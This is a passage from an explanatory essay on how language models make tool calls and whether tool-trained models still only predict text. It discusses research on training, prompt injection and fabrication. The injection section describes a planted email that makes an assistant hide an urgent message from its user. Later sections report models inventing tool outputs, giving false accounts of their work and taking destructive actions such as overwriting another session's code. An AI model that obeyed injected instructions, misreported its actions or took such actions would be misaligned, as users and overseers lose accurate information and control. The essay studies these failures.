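The experiment changed more than the format, though. The prompt for the written list also asked the model to think first, which may have helped by itself. Johnson and colleagues suggest several causes besides the looser format: the model chose tools in a separate step from the reply, had to consider every tool by name, worked from a shorter prompt, and wrote in the natural language that makes up most of its training data. The experiment can't separate the effects of these causes. The tools took no arguments and each trial was a single turn, so the results don't cover tasks like Pi's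 edits, where most of the work is writing the arguments.

These results are compatible with the gains from masking, because a mask repairs the form of a call the model has already begun, while Johnson and colleagues measured whether the model picked the right tools. A strict format could make calls better formed but the choice of tools worse. Ronacher was wary of constrained decoding for this reason and still thinks it can reduce quality in general, but Pi's invented keys made him more favourable to it.

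### When the same string is and isn't a call

An essay about ReAct might quote the line `Action: wikipedia: England`. If a model wrote that essay inside Willison's program, the regular expression would match the quotation and the program would search Wikipedia. Philosophers distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. A reader would see that the essay only mentions the line as an example, but the program can detect that difference only if the format encodes it.

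Special tokens make quoting safer. The model can spell out a marker's name in ordinary characters, which have different token numbers from the marker itself, and the harness won't treat it as a call. If the sampler draws the reserved token instead, the harness treats the passage as a call, even in the middle of an essay. In formats that use ordinary characters as tags, a quoted tag can still be taken for a call. XGrammar-2, the engine built by Li and colleagues, scans free text for a tag that names a function. Once the tag is complete, the engine allows only text that fits that function's grammar, so an essay that quoted the tag would have to continue with the function's arguments.

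Conversely, if someone runs gpt-oss in a bare sampling loop with no harness, the model can produce the Tokyo weather call token for token, but no weather service receives a request. The probabilities and the string can be identical to those in a run with a harness, so whatever makes only one of the outputs a tool call must lie outside the string. Bölük's emoji are another example, since 🔍2=7 operates a keypad in one program and is a meaningless reply in any other.

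The model emits only text, but a tool call is an event that also depends on the harness. The text becomes a call when the harness treats it as a request, much as a signed form becomes an application when an office accepts it. Someone who holds only the implementation claim can agree with this, because that claim is about the model's contribution.

Tool results can also include more than text. OpenAI allows a tool to return an image or a file as well as a string. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots depends on image results, because the position of a button may not be written anywhere in text. A model that accepts images converts them into lists of numbers, which are placed in its input alongside the word tokens. Its input is then no longer only text, but its output is still a probability distribution over the next token, and it requests a click by emitting tokens. The implementation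 claim therefore still holds if it covers only the model's output.

Users also can't read some of the input they send. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that can include a compaction item, which Bolin describes as encrypted. The user's program stores this item and sends it back, but an outsider can't tell whether it contains an ordinary summary or some other record of the conversation. OpenAI also requires developers to return any reasoning items that came with a call when they send the call's result. The effect of thinking blocks on Pi's edits suggests that such material can change later calls. A user who sees only the visible messages may therefore be unable to explain why the model made a particular call, even though the call itself is plain text.

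### Instructions hidden in tool results

If a tool returns text, the model receives it in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions and the user's request. This makes it possible to attack the model by hiding instructions in material it will process, which is called prompt injection. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the material comes from an outside source, such as an email or a web page.

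In the agent loop, the second prompt is P₁ = P₀ + y₀ + r₀, and the tool result r₀ can contain text written by a stranger. The model has no separate input reserved for trusted commands. The harness puts markers around the tool result, but these are also tokens, and the model treats the enclosed text as information rather than commands only to the extent that it has been trained to. Willison's early program had no such markers and sent each result to the model as a user message.

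Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured this vulnerability in a public competition. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a competitor has written one of the emails, a fake advertisement. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an important email about a deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and gives the user no hint of anything unusual. Across 41 such scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). The success rate by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

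Dziemian and colleagues call these results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The competitors could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker usually lacks, so the figures don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, and newer models have since appeared.

A model can follow an injected instruction and still complete the user's task. *INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark, found that GPT-5 often treated instructions in files and tool results as steps the task required, and carried them out along with the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would usually have found nothing wrong.

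Strict mode doesn't protect against this. A call that marks an email as read has a valid name and valid arguments, so it passes the mask whether the instruction came from the user or from an advertisement. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a format that puts outside material in blocks marked as data, and a training method that teaches the model to read these blocks without following instructions inside them. Such training can make the model less likely to obey a hidden command, but it only changes the model's probabilities, so it can't rule the command out the way a mask rules out an invalid token.

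## Whether a model trained to use tools is still predicting text

The training claim says that developers trained the model only to predict existing text. This is true of pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers run the model over a huge collection of text and adjust its weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. For a text x₁, …, x_T, the pretraining loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

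θ stands for the weights, T is the number of tokens, and p_θ(xₜ | …) is the probability the model gave the token at position t, given all the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. If a passage is followed by one word in 70% of the texts that contain it and by another in 30%, the model minimizes its average loss by giving those words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A pretrained model's output is therefore an estimate of what comes next in a text.

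### Toolformer

Developers can also use this loss to teach tool use. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) started with ordinary web text and GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model. They prompted the model with a few examples for each tool to insert calls into the text. They then ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict.

In one sentence, 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, pass a test. Just before "29%", the model inserted a call to a calculator with the input 400 / 1400, and the calculator returned 0.29. The rule for keeping such a call is

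L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

L⁺ is the loss on the following tokens when the model has both the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss without the result, either with no call or with the call alone, whichever is lower. The threshold τ sets how far L⁺ must fall below L⁻. Only the next five tokens count, and the first has a third of the total weight.

Suppose GPT-J gives "29" a probability of 0.02 without the calculator's result and 0.9 with it, and the other tokens stay the same. The loss falls by (log 0.9 − log 0.02) / 3 = 1.27, so the call passes a threshold of 1. If the model had given "29" a probability of 0.2 without the result, the loss would fall by only 0.50 and the call would not pass. In total, 994 calculator calls and 60,974 Wikipedia searches passed that threshold.

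Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the expanded text with a standard language-modelling objective. The deflationary claim fits this system well, because they kept a call only if it helped the model predict existing text. The fit isn't perfect, since GPT-J itself had written the calls it later learned to predict. To get more calls during sampling, the software also started one whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely tokens, even if another token was more likely.

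### Learning from transcripts

OpenAI introduced function calling later in 2023, with models it had fine-tuned to detect when a function was needed and respond with JSON. The blog post *How LLMs are trained for function calling* notes that OpenAI didn't explain how it fine-tuned them. In the methods other developers published, a language model typically writes requests that would require a given function, and the developers train their models on the resulting examples.

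This kind of training, called supervised fine-tuning, has the same form of loss as pretraining. The main differences are that the text is a transcript of successful tool use and that developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens. A model trained this way resembles McGoldrick's first chess program, which predicts a grandmaster's move. The model still predicts text, although the text may be synthetic and the training may make the model worse at predicting ordinary web pages. According to the blog post, instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, usually had this effect.

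### Rewarding the final answer

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use tools without giving it transcripts to copy. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine over Wikipedia. The prompt explained which tags start a search and which mark the final answer, but included no example of a search. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to search more often.

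Leaving out a term discussed below, the training objective is

J(θ) = E[ (1 / Σₜ mₜ) Σₜ mₜ min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ) ].

Training maximises J, whereas pretraining minimises L. The symbols are:

- E is the average over questions and over the trajectories that the model samples for them. A trajectory y₁, …, y_T contains everything after the question, including search results.
- mₜ is the loss mask. It is 1 if the model generated token t and 0 if the search engine returned it. Dividing by Σₜ mₜ gives an average over the model's own tokens.
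- ρₜ is the probability that the current policy gives to token t, divided by the probability it had under the policy that sampled the trajectory.
- Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive value makes the token more probable and a negative value makes it less probable.
- clip keeps ρₜ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, to limit how far one update can move the policy. Jin and colleagues set ε to 0.2.

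Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) computes the advantage by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing their rewards. If one of five answers is right, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Every token the model wrote in the successful trajectory gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2, and every token it wrote in the others gets −0.5. If all five are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

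### Which tokens count

One test question from Jin and colleagues asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. A model trained with the same kind of reward as Search-R1, but without a search engine, guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 found that the singer was Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace. The table shows the rest of its trajectory, shortened and with invented token counts.

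| Part of the trajectory | Written by | Tokens | Pretraining loss | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: the singer is Britney Spears, so find her birthplace | Model | 20 | Counts | Counts |
| Call: search for "Britney Spears birthplace" | Model | 5 | Counts | Counts |
| Result: a passage saying Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi | Search engine | 100 | Counts | Masked |
| Answer: McComb, Mississippi | Model | 5 | Counts | Counts |

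If this trajectory were a document in a pretraining collection, all 130 tokens would count toward the loss, and most of the loss could come from the encyclopedia passage. In reward training, only the model's 30 tokens count. The passage still affects the answer, because the model has the passage in context when it writes.

The two methods also treat a wrong answer differently. If the document ended in "Houston", pretraining would make "Houston" more probable because the document contains it. In reward training, the same ending gets no reward. If other attempts at the question succeeded, the update makes "Houston" less probable, along with everything else the model wrote in that trajectory.

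### What the probabilities mean after reward training

Pretraining and reward training use nearly the same mathematics, which a defender of the training claim can cite as support. Both change the model's parameters along the gradient of log p(token), the direction that makes a token more probable. Pretraining gives every token a weight of 1, while reward training, at the start of an update, gives each unmasked token a weight of Aₜ. But reward training applies these weights to text the model has just generated, and the weights can be negative, which makes the model worse at predicting that text.

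The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary both before and after tool-use training, but the training changes the objective those probabilities are fitted to. Suppose that, after a certain kind of question, 30% of texts continue with a search and 70% with a guess, and that searching leads to the right answer 80% of the time and guessing 30% of the time. If p is the probability that the model searches, the pretraining loss is lowest at p = 0.3. The expected reward is 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, which is highest at p = 1. Always searching is therefore the best policy, even though a probability of 1 is a badly wrong estimate of how often texts continue with a search.

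The term left out of the objective gives the defender a better reply. Jin and colleagues penalise the policy for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If training reached the exact optimum, the policy would be

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward for answering question x with trajectory y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Jin and colleagues set β to 0.001, so a correct trajectory gains a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ over an incorrect one. The ideal policy would then be almost exactly the starting model's distribution, restricted to trajectories that end in the right answer. In this sense it predicts what the starting model would write if it turned out to be right.

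This fits the view that later training only shifts what the base model already contains. Verma (2026) takes a similar position in "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", a chapter of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. But the reward depends on the answer being right, and the starting model's distribution doesn't identify which trajectories meet that condition. Some developers also drop the penalty. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) removed it when they trained models to solve maths problems with a code interpreter, because it can hinder exploration of new behaviour.

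### What happens without the mask

Jin and colleagues repeated their training without the loss mask. The average score over seven question-answering datasets fell from 0.431 to 0.343 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.303 to 0.262 for the smaller one. The larger model did better with the mask on all seven datasets. The smaller one did better with it on five and slightly worse on the other two (0.049 against 0.053, and 0.088 against 0.104).

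Without the mask, the retrieved passages received the same reward-weighted updates as the model's own tokens. A passage became more probable if it appeared in a successful trajectory and less probable if it appeared in a failed one, even if it was an accurate copy of Wikipedia. The experiment shows that giving the model credit or blame for text it didn't write is harmful. It didn't test whether learning to predict search results harms a model. Bai and colleagues also mask tool feedback, to stop the model from learning "unstable and variable outputs".

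### How reward training fails

A model trained on rewards can exploit flaws in the reward. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Other failures come from the tool results, because they stay in the context even though the mask removes them from the loss.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, studied this problem in models that solve maths problems by writing and running Python code over several turns. The interpreter's output can look very different from the text the model saw in pretraining. After such output, the model samples very low-probability tokens more often. These tokens join the context for the next turn and make later turns even stranger, and in one example the fourth turn was nonsense.

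Low-probability tokens can also cause very large updates. Xue and colleagues show that the size of the gradient for a sampled token c, measured at the model's raw scores, is proportional to

ρₜ |A| √(1 − 2P(c) + Σⱼ P(j)²),

where P(c) is the token's probability and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If only two tokens are possible, the square root equals √2 (1 − P(c)). That is 0.14 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 1.41 for one with a probability of 0.001, ten times as much. The ratio ρₜ can add to this. Clipping puts no upper limit on ρₜ when the advantage is negative, so if an update raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the gradient grows by another factor of ten.

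The remedy is to discard every trajectory that contains a "void turn", one with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. With this filter, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.5 on a 2024 American maths competition, compared with 22.1 for a baseline without tools. Training without the filter was unstable and did worse than training without tools. So a policy still depends on what the model learned in pretraining, and can break down on input unlike anything it saw there.

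In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a failure in how models used the markers of the tool-call format. They trained two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 tasks that required several tool calls. In the smaller model, pieces of the call format began to appear in ordinary prose. Later, most of its outputs consisted of the marker that opens a tool call, immediately followed by the marker that ends the message. The smaller model's average benchmark score fell from 3.5% to zero, and the larger model's from 12.5% to 1.5%.

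Hao and colleagues then tested the smaller model on a different benchmark with unfamiliar tools. They used both the call format from training and a new one:

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Score in the familiar format | Score in a new format |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on transcripts | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.0 | 24.8 |

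The model trained on rewards had kept most of its ability, but the familiar format triggered the degenerate output. The model trained on transcripts had become dependent on the format it had copied. Even the untrained model scored zero on the multi-turn tasks in the new format, so the ability that survived was mainly for handling simpler requests. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning prevented the collapse and raised the smaller model's score on the original benchmark to as much as 25.8%.

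The collapsed model is hard to describe as predicting existing text, because its training text would not make an end marker likely right after an opening marker. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of particular tokens until they no longer formed a call.

### Learning the form of a call without its function

A model can also keep the format and lose the connection to the tools. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, studied a method in which a student model generates its own trajectories and a teacher model scores every token the student wrote. The advantage is

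Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | …) − log π_student(yₜ | …),

so a token becomes more probable when the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. The student learns to write what the teacher would write, which is a kind of prediction. But the target is another model's distribution, and in the experiment on household tasks described here, reinforcement learning had shaped that teacher.

The student had 4 billion parameters and trained on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as putting a bowl on a coffee table. Its success rate rose from 12.9% to 85.5% in the game but fell from 41.5% to 6.6% on a customer-service benchmark with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. In one conversation, the student asked for the customer's user ID and, in the same output, called the lookup tool with an example ID from the tool definition. The game always returns information after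 an action, so a student trained only on the game had no practice in waiting for a person to reply.

Kong and colleagues also tried a version that removed all negative feedback, so the student learned only from tokens the teacher favoured. This student succeeded in 80% of the household tasks but only 3.6% of the customer-service tasks. In the customer-service tasks, it made 8,573 well-formed calls that parsed as JSON, but 7,531 of them (88%) named tools that did not exist, such as `call_tool` and `action`.

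The student had learned the markers and the JSON fields for a name and arguments that both tasks used, but not that the name must match one of the tool definitions in the context. This may be because the game had only one tool, so the correct name was always the same. The word `action` may also come from the game, where it labels that tool's only argument. Ronacher has a similar hypothesis about Pi's invented keys, that training in one harness leaves habits that fail in another.

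In these runs, the student model predicted tokens and the parser accepted them, but the tool they named didn't exist. Constrained decoding could have blocked the invented names, but the student would still have had to choose the right tool from the real ones. The 88% figure comes from a deliberately one-sided version of the method, so it doesn't show how often distilled models invent tools in general. A student could also learn the lost skill. When Kong and colleagues trained one on both kinds of task, with a separate teacher for each, it succeeded in 68.9% of the customer-service tasks and 83.4% of the household tasks.

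### Training agents to predict tool results

Masking tool results is common, but some researchers now argue against it, as the title of *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) makes plain. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, tested the alternative on agents that work in a command-line terminal. Their loss is

L = L_GRPO + λ L_Env, with L_Env = −(1/Z) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

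where the sum runs only over tokens that the terminal returned, Z is the number of tokens in the tool results, and λ sets the weight of this part. L_Env has the same form as the pretraining loss. L_GRPO is the reward-based loss on the model's own tokens, written so that training minimises it. ECHO thus rewards the model for its actions and separately trains it to predict their results, so an accurate error message never becomes less probable just because the task failed.

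On 100 held-out tasks, reinforcement learning alone raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 34.2% to 54.9%, and ECHO raised it to 63.7%. On a harder public benchmark, TerminalBench-2.0, the model's success rate was 2.7% with reinforcement learning alone and 5.2% with ECHO. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the rates were 5.2% and 10.8%. For a model that had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations, ECHO raised the rate on that benchmark only from 7.6% to 7.9%.

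Shrivastava and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted terminal output in trajectories generated by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed this, even though it made the models much better at the tasks. With ECHO, the 14-billion-parameter model's average loss on terminal output fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on the held-out tasks. This means the typical probability it gave the correct token rose from 0.79 to 0.93.

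ECHO weakens the contrast between prediction and tool training, because next-token prediction can be a useful part of learning to use tools. In some settings, predicting terminal output improved the agent on new tasks without any reward. But ECHO doesn't show that tool training is only next-token prediction. Its main method still uses reward to train the choice of commands, and the terminal output it predicts didn't exist until the model ran a command. With reinforcement learning alone, a model can also get better at using a terminal without getting much better at predicting its output.

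Too much weight on prediction harms the agent. Shrivastava and colleagues set this weight, λ, to 0.05. At 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into actions whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. *EnvRL* (2026), which adds predicting future states to reinforcement learning, reduces the weight on prediction as training goes on.

Much of a tool result may not be worth predicting. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) examined 1,000 of the tokens that were hardest for a model to predict in a simulated online shop. Surface details, mostly product identifiers, made up 81% of them, and only 0.2% mattered for the task. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) questions whether predicting the next tool result more accurately leads to better choices. In its alternative method, the agent writes its own training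 targets about the environment, which raised success rates by up to 6.3 percentage points over predicting the raw results.

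## The difference between predicting a result and receiving one

Training like that in ECHO can make a model good at predicting what a command will print, but running the command still adds something that even a correct prediction lacks.

### Two identical transcripts

Suppose a user asks how many lines there are in a file called `notes.txt`. The model writes a call to a `shell` tool with the command `wc -l notes.txt`, which counts lines. In one system, the marker that ends a tool call is a stop token, so sampling stops there, and the harness runs the command and appends the result, 212. In a second system, the developer forgot to make the marker a stop token, so sampling continues and the model itself generates a complete tool message containing the number 212. Both systems correctly answer that the file has 212 lines, but the second is right only by luck.

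The two transcripts can be the same token for token. When they are, the model computes the same probabilities for everything that follows, because the context is its only input. Nothing in the text or in the model's later computation shows which number came from the file.

The difference appears when the file changes. If someone adds a line, the first system reports 213. The second reports 212 again, provided the sampler makes the same random draws. Let w be the number of lines in the file and c the context up to the end of the call. The made-up result r follows

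P(r | c, w) = p(r | c),

so with the context fixed, it doesn't depend on the file. The real result is a function of both, r = f(c, w).

A prediction can be right, because the context or the training data may contain information about the file. But an exact match becomes less likely as the output gets longer. At the larger ECHO model's average loss of 0.07 per token, a sampled prediction would match a 50-token terminal output exactly with a probability of e^(−0.07 × 50), or about 0.03.

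In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested whether an agent's answer depends on what its tool returns. The test harness intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one. For example, it replaced London with Manchester, so the agent received the weather for Manchester. Gurram compared each altered run with a normal run of the same model on the same task. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and every call was valid, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Most of these answers therefore depended on what the tool returned.

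Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, had nearly the same error rate in the normal runs (94.9%) as in the altered ones (95.4%). It ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was almost never a result to corrupt. Its answers still looked plausible. A crude text comparison with a description of the task marked 63.4% of its normal runs correct, while a program that checked the calls and the reported values accepted only 5.6%.

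In this experiment, a random number generator seeded with the call's arguments made up the weather, so an answer can depend on a tool without depending on the actual weather. The same was true of Educated Guesswork's temperature tool, which always returned 25. An answer reflects the state of the world only if it depends on the result and the result depends on the world.

### How often models invent results

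Gurram reports a failure much like the forgotten stop token. Across 13 mostly older models, agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. In 462 of the proprietary models' 469 runs with no tool call, the model wrote an action and a final answer in the same output. The harness had no stop sequence and gave priority to the final answer, so it ended the run before executing the action. These rates therefore reflect the harness as well as the model. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with built-in function calling.

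Models can also invent results when they have no tools. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude models before Claude Mythos Preview often wrote both a tool call and its result, as if a shell or database had run. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a test of this behaviour, using 500 prompts that asked the model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it a tool to do so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing output on 87% of the prompts and Claude Opus 4.8 on 95%. Anthropic built the set from prompts that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had failed, so these rates aren't estimates of how often models invent output in ordinary use.

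Newer models seem to do this less. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the share of training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On the same set of environments, the share was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier flagged only clear-cut cases, and it covered false reports of any kind, not just those about tool results.

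In an example from Anthropic's own engineering work, a user and Mythos 5 were looking for bugs in software that stores credentials. The model opened a session to test whether two credentials with the same name would clash, did nothing further in it, and reported that they clashed. When the user asked for proof, the model checked the session, found no events, and wrote that "we never looked". The report alone could not have shown whether the test had been run, because a report of a real test might have used the same words. The evidence was in the session's log, which the model had not written.

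In other cases the tool runs but returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that it could answer only with a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The harness forced a call, and every call failed. When the tool returned an error status, the model never gave a dishonest answer. When the tool returned the status "ok" but `[REDACTED]` in place of the value, 45.3% of the model's answers were dishonest. Across all eight types of failure, the rate was 14.1%.

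Sethi and colleagues count an answer as dishonest if it repeats the unusable value as though it were the balance, or gives a false reason for withholding it, so not every dishonest answer is an invented number. They cut the rate to 0.87% by instructing the model to write a line with the status OK or FAILED before its answer. The model evidently could recognise most of these failures but often didn't report them without the instruction.

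Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar problem in longer tasks. They gave four agents a real file system, working databases and a local web server, then introduced faults into the tools. Across 2,100 runs, the agents stated a wrong answer as fact 6% to 26% of the time, depending on the agent. Typically the agent accepted faulty data when it first appeared and based the rest of its answer on that data. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports that agents facing broken tools also guessed results, ran simulations nobody had asked for, and substituted other sources without telling the user.

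### Conditioning and intervention

When a model invents a result, it then continues from it as if it were evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind, explains this error with a small game. One box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert, who knows where the prize is, always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

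Let θ be the box that holds the prize, with each box equally likely, and let a be the box that someone opens. In the records, every opened box contains a prize. If the model watches the expert open box 1, it should therefore be certain that a prize will appear:

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

Now the model has to play without access to θ, so it gives each box a probability of one half, and the sampler draws box 1. If the model treats this draw like a move by the expert, the same formula applies and the model again gives the prize probability 1. It would do the same if the sampler had drawn box 2.

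The mistake is to condition on the action. To condition on an event is to update one's beliefs on having observed it. The expert's choice is good evidence about θ because θ caused it. The model's choice came from a random draw, and θ had no influence on it. An intervention, written do(a), represents an action of this kind. It sets a variable from outside and cuts the link between that variable and its usual causes, so the action no longer carries information about them. The probability of the prize is then

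P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. Conditioning uses P(θ | a), the belief about the boxes after seeing the expert's choice, while intervening keeps P(θ), the belief before seeing it.

Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds a frog. If it treated its choice as an intervention, it can work out that the prize is in box 2. If it conditioned on its choice, it had given the frog a probability of zero, and no arrangement of the boxes fits both that belief and what it found.

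Real experts make mistakes and real outcomes are noisy, so the paper also includes a gentler example with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. After the model has pulled an arm a and seen the outcome o, its belief about which arm is best is

- P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) if it conditions on its own pull, and
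- P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a) if it treats the pull as an intervention.

With the example's numbers, these formulas give the following probabilities that the arm the model just pulled is the best one:

| | Conditioning on the pull | Treating the pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After a pull that pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| After a pull that pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

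In the last row, the error moves the belief in the wrong direction. A pull that pays nothing is evidence against the arm, so the correct belief falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.08. The model that conditions on its own pull assigns the arm a higher probability than before, because it also treats the pull as an expert's recommendation.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls for each method. One run with conditioning settled almost immediately on a bad arm and won only 5 times. All three runs with interventions pulled the best arm at least 8 times in their last 10 pulls.

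A model that invents a tool result can mistake its own output for evidence. In a transcript of real tool use, the number after `wc -l notes.txt` is excellent evidence about the file, because the file's contents determined it. When the model generates that number itself, the number is one of the model's own actions, but it appears where an observation normally would. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes the same confusion in ordinary text, where a model writes that Maxwell is the author of something and then has that statement in its context at the next step. If the model treats the statement as evidence, it is treating its own guess as a fact.

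### When the error disappears

Ortega and colleagues don't claim that every sequence model makes this mistake. If the model can see where the prize is before it chooses, conditioning and intervening give the same answer:

P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a)).

The choice can't bias the model's predictions about θ, because the model already has θ. The effect is also small when the observations contain nearly everything the expert knew. This is roughly true of a coding agent that has just read all of a short file. Its own edit doesn't bias its predictions about the file's earlier contents, because those are in the context.

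Training can correct the error too. In a method that Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model samples its own action and continues from it, and an expert then reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. Recorded demonstrations don't show what the expert would have done after a different move, so Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of training from recordings alone.

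A model can also avoid the problem by learning from its own attempts. Suppose it opened boxes at random 1,000 times and trained on what it found. About half of those records would contain a frog, and the ordinary conditional probability of a prize would be one half, the same as for an intervention. ECHO trains on this kind of data, and the rewards in Search-R1 also depend on the model's own searches.

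The game shows that predicting what comes next in other people's records differs from predicting what will follow a model's own action. A model can be perfect at the first task and no better than chance at the second. In both tasks, it learns what is in the box only when someone opens it. But the game doesn't refute the claim that the model only predicts, because a model that has learned the right probabilities still produces a distribution over the next token.

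### Side effects

Some commands are run mainly for what they change. On Unix-like systems, `rm notes.txt` deletes the file and normally prints nothing. A model could correctly predict this empty output, but the file would still be there unless the command was executed. Once the harness runs the command, the file is gone, even if no result is ever added to the context.

"It only outputs text" is therefore true of the model but not of the whole system, so it would be poor reassurance for someone about to connect an agent to a company's database. The shell deleted the file, as a defender of the slogan could point out, but it ran that command only because the model generated it.

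Anthropic's tests of destructive behaviour offer a comparison like the matched transcripts, but for actions instead of results. The company took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before that point, and let several models continue for up to eight actions. When a model read a file, the test returned the actual file, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tool's response to every other command. A command to delete a database would have produced a believable reply in the test without deleting anything, while the same tokens in a live session could have destroyed the database.

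The test can still measure what a model tends to do, because the model's behaviour depends on its context. Mythos 5 took destructive actions more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to have wider effects, such as on shared databases instead of local code. In one live session at Anthropic, a Claude model force-pushed its code, replacing the shared version of the branch with its own and overwriting a change made by a second Claude session. That change was not part of the first model's transcript.

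### When another model plays the search engine

A result from outside the model can itself be a prediction. In *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Alibaba trained models to search the web without using a search engine. When the model in training wrote a query, a second language model generated five short documents in reply. If a model can learn to search this way, there may seem to be no difference between predicting a result and receiving one.

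Sun and colleagues first trained the second model, the simulator, on documents that a real search engine had returned. During training, the simulator's prompt contained the user's question, its correct answer, and an instruction to write either useful or misleading documents. The share of misleading documents grew as training went on. The table gives the average scores of a 3-billion-parameter model on seven question-answering datasets after training with different sources of search results.

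| Source of search results during training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.8 |
| Simulator with 3 billion parameters | 30.5 |
| Simulator with 7 billion parameters | 33.5 |
| Simulator with 14 billion parameters | 34.5 |
| Google | 32.8 |

The largest simulator did slightly better than Google, apparently because the researchers could control the difficulty. When they kept the share of misleading documents at one half, the score was 32.6%, about the same as with Google.

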